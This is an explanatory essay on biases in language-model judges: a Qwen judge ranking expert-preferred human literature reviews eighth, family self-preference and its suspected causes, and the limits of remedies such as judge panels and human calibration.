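### A judge that ranked people eighth

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger distortion when the competitors included people. They had 105 researchers with experience of writing papers on AI compare anonymous drafts of literature reviews on subjects they knew. The researchers gave about 3,000 judgements on five questions, including which draft they would rather use as a starting point. When a match between a human and a machine draft had a clear winner, the human draft won 77% of the time.

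The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B. The table shows the ratings for overall usefulness.

| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | Qwen judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
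| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The judge ranked the human drafts eighth, although the experts ranked them first. It rated GPT-5.2 above the humans by 2,180 Elo points, which implies odds of about 280,000 to 1 in GPT-5.2's favor, and 500 comparisons are too few to establish such odds. Bradley–Terry ratings spread this far apart when one side wins nearly every comparison.

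The judge ranked the machines in almost the same order as the experts did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Including the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, which doesn't follow from these ratings, so they may have calculated it on different comparisons.) A test that included only machines would have made this judge look excellent, and a creative-writing leaderboard with no human stories could make its judge look excellent for the same reason.

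The judge and the experts disagreed on the order of only two pairs of AI systems, and in both the judge put a Qwen system higher. Family preference could explain this, but so could chance, since the experts' ratings for these pairs were only 18 and 38 points apart. Family preference cannot explain the judge's low rating of the human drafts, because it also placed GPT-5.2 and Sonar far above both Qwen systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge rated machine prose highly for its fluency rather than its quality. Literature reviews are very different from fiction, but GPT-4o made a similar error on literary prose, choosing AI excerpts over human ones in more than 90% of pairs.

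### Possible causes

One theory is that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. In earlier work, models that were better at recognising their own text also tended to favour it more. But recognition cannot easily explain why judges favour sibling models almost as much as themselves. On 200 questions, Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference at 1.24 places with the answering models' names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. If recognition were the main cause, showing the names should have increased self-preference.

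Labels can still affect scores. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection of story ingredients was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 4.9 on average and the others 4.5, whichever model had really made them. The two studies may disagree because a label like "your own" is explicit, whereas a model may not associate the name GPT-5.6 Sol with itself. The judges in the medical study also ranked eight answers against each other, while those in the story study scored one selection at a time.

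The familiar-wording explanation has better support. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to that model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families. Judges also tended to choose the more predictable answer. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The near absence of self-preference for story ingredients also fits this explanation, because all the models chose from the same ready-made sentences.

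This does not prove that familiar wording causes the preference. Models from one family may write in a style that judges from the same family score highly for its quality, and that style would also be predictable to those judges. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that changes how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

Similar training could produce both the familiar wording and the shared preferences, and it could explain why judges favour other models from the same developer. But they don't do so consistently. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, GPT-5 favoured the responses of an old version of GPT-4 by 11.0 points, while GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them by 7.0. Sharing a developer is evidently a crude measure of how similar two models are. Pombal and colleagues add that most models are probably related to some degree, because they are trained on similar data or on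 one another's outputs.

### What the remedies can do

Hiding the authors' names is easy and prevents labels from affecting scores, but it does not hide the writing style. The 1.22-place advantage in the medical study appeared with the names hidden.

Separate criteria may reduce self-preference, depending on how the judge uses them. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. In the medical study, judges scored five criteria and then gave an overall ranking that did not have to follow the scores. Their self-preference was 1.22 places, about the same as the 1.26 places without criteria.

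A leaderboard can also restrict each comparison to judges unrelated to either writer. This removes family preference to the extent that the relationships between models are known. It doesn't exclude a judge whose outputs another company used to train one of the writers, and it doesn't help when every available judge prefers machine prose.

A panel of judges from several model families spreads self-preference across those families but does not remove it. If the panel has one judge from each of four families, and judges favour their own family by an average of 6.7 points, each family's texts gain about 1.7 points from their own judge. These gains roughly cancel when texts from two of the four families are compared. A model from any other family gets no such gain, so a panel of judges from large developers slightly disadvantages small ones. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five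 families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including many families.

The make-up of a panel can also change individual results. When one judge on a panel was related to one of the two writers, the outcome differed from Awuni and colleagues' balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Part of this is ordinary disagreement between judges, since removing one model family from the balanced panel changed 2% to 13% of outcomes.

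### When every judge makes the same mistake

Suppose each judge on a panel picks the readers' choice 70% of the time. If the judges make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

If judges share a preference for machine prose, adding more of them can make a panel agree with experts less often. Suppose each judge agrees with the experts on only 40% of comparisons between human and machine drafts. Even if the judges' errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote of three judges agrees with the experts 35% of the time, and a majority vote of nine only 27%.

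Agreement within a panel of model judges is poor evidence that the panel is right, because the judges often make the same mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges were wrong on 38% of comparisons overall, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this, since agreement was almost the same within model families (κ = 0.30) as between them (κ = 0.29). In LitReview Arena, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on overall usefulness in 75% of comparisons, while the Qwen judge agreed with the experts in 61%. The experts agreed with each other in 86%, so taste alone doesn't explain why the judges disagreed with them.

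Human calibration is the only one of these remedies that brings in a standard from outside the models. Zhao and colleagues showed the same Qwen model examples of the experts' verdicts on similar drafts, along with research suggestions. The model's correlation with the experts' ranking rose from 0.467 to 0.792. Randomly chosen examples helped less, so the gain did not come only from having more text to read. However, the suggestions all came from human drafts, and human drafts usually won, so the judge may have partly learned to recognise human work. Testing the judge on pairs of human drafts would check this, since recognising human authorship would not help it choose between them.

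A judge can also be trained on human ratings instead of relying on a language model's own preferences. Stahl and colleagues trained small reward models on people's ratings of story feedback. The reward models' scores correlated with new human ratings of constructiveness at 0.43, slightly higher than the 0.38 for a panel of much larger LLM judges.
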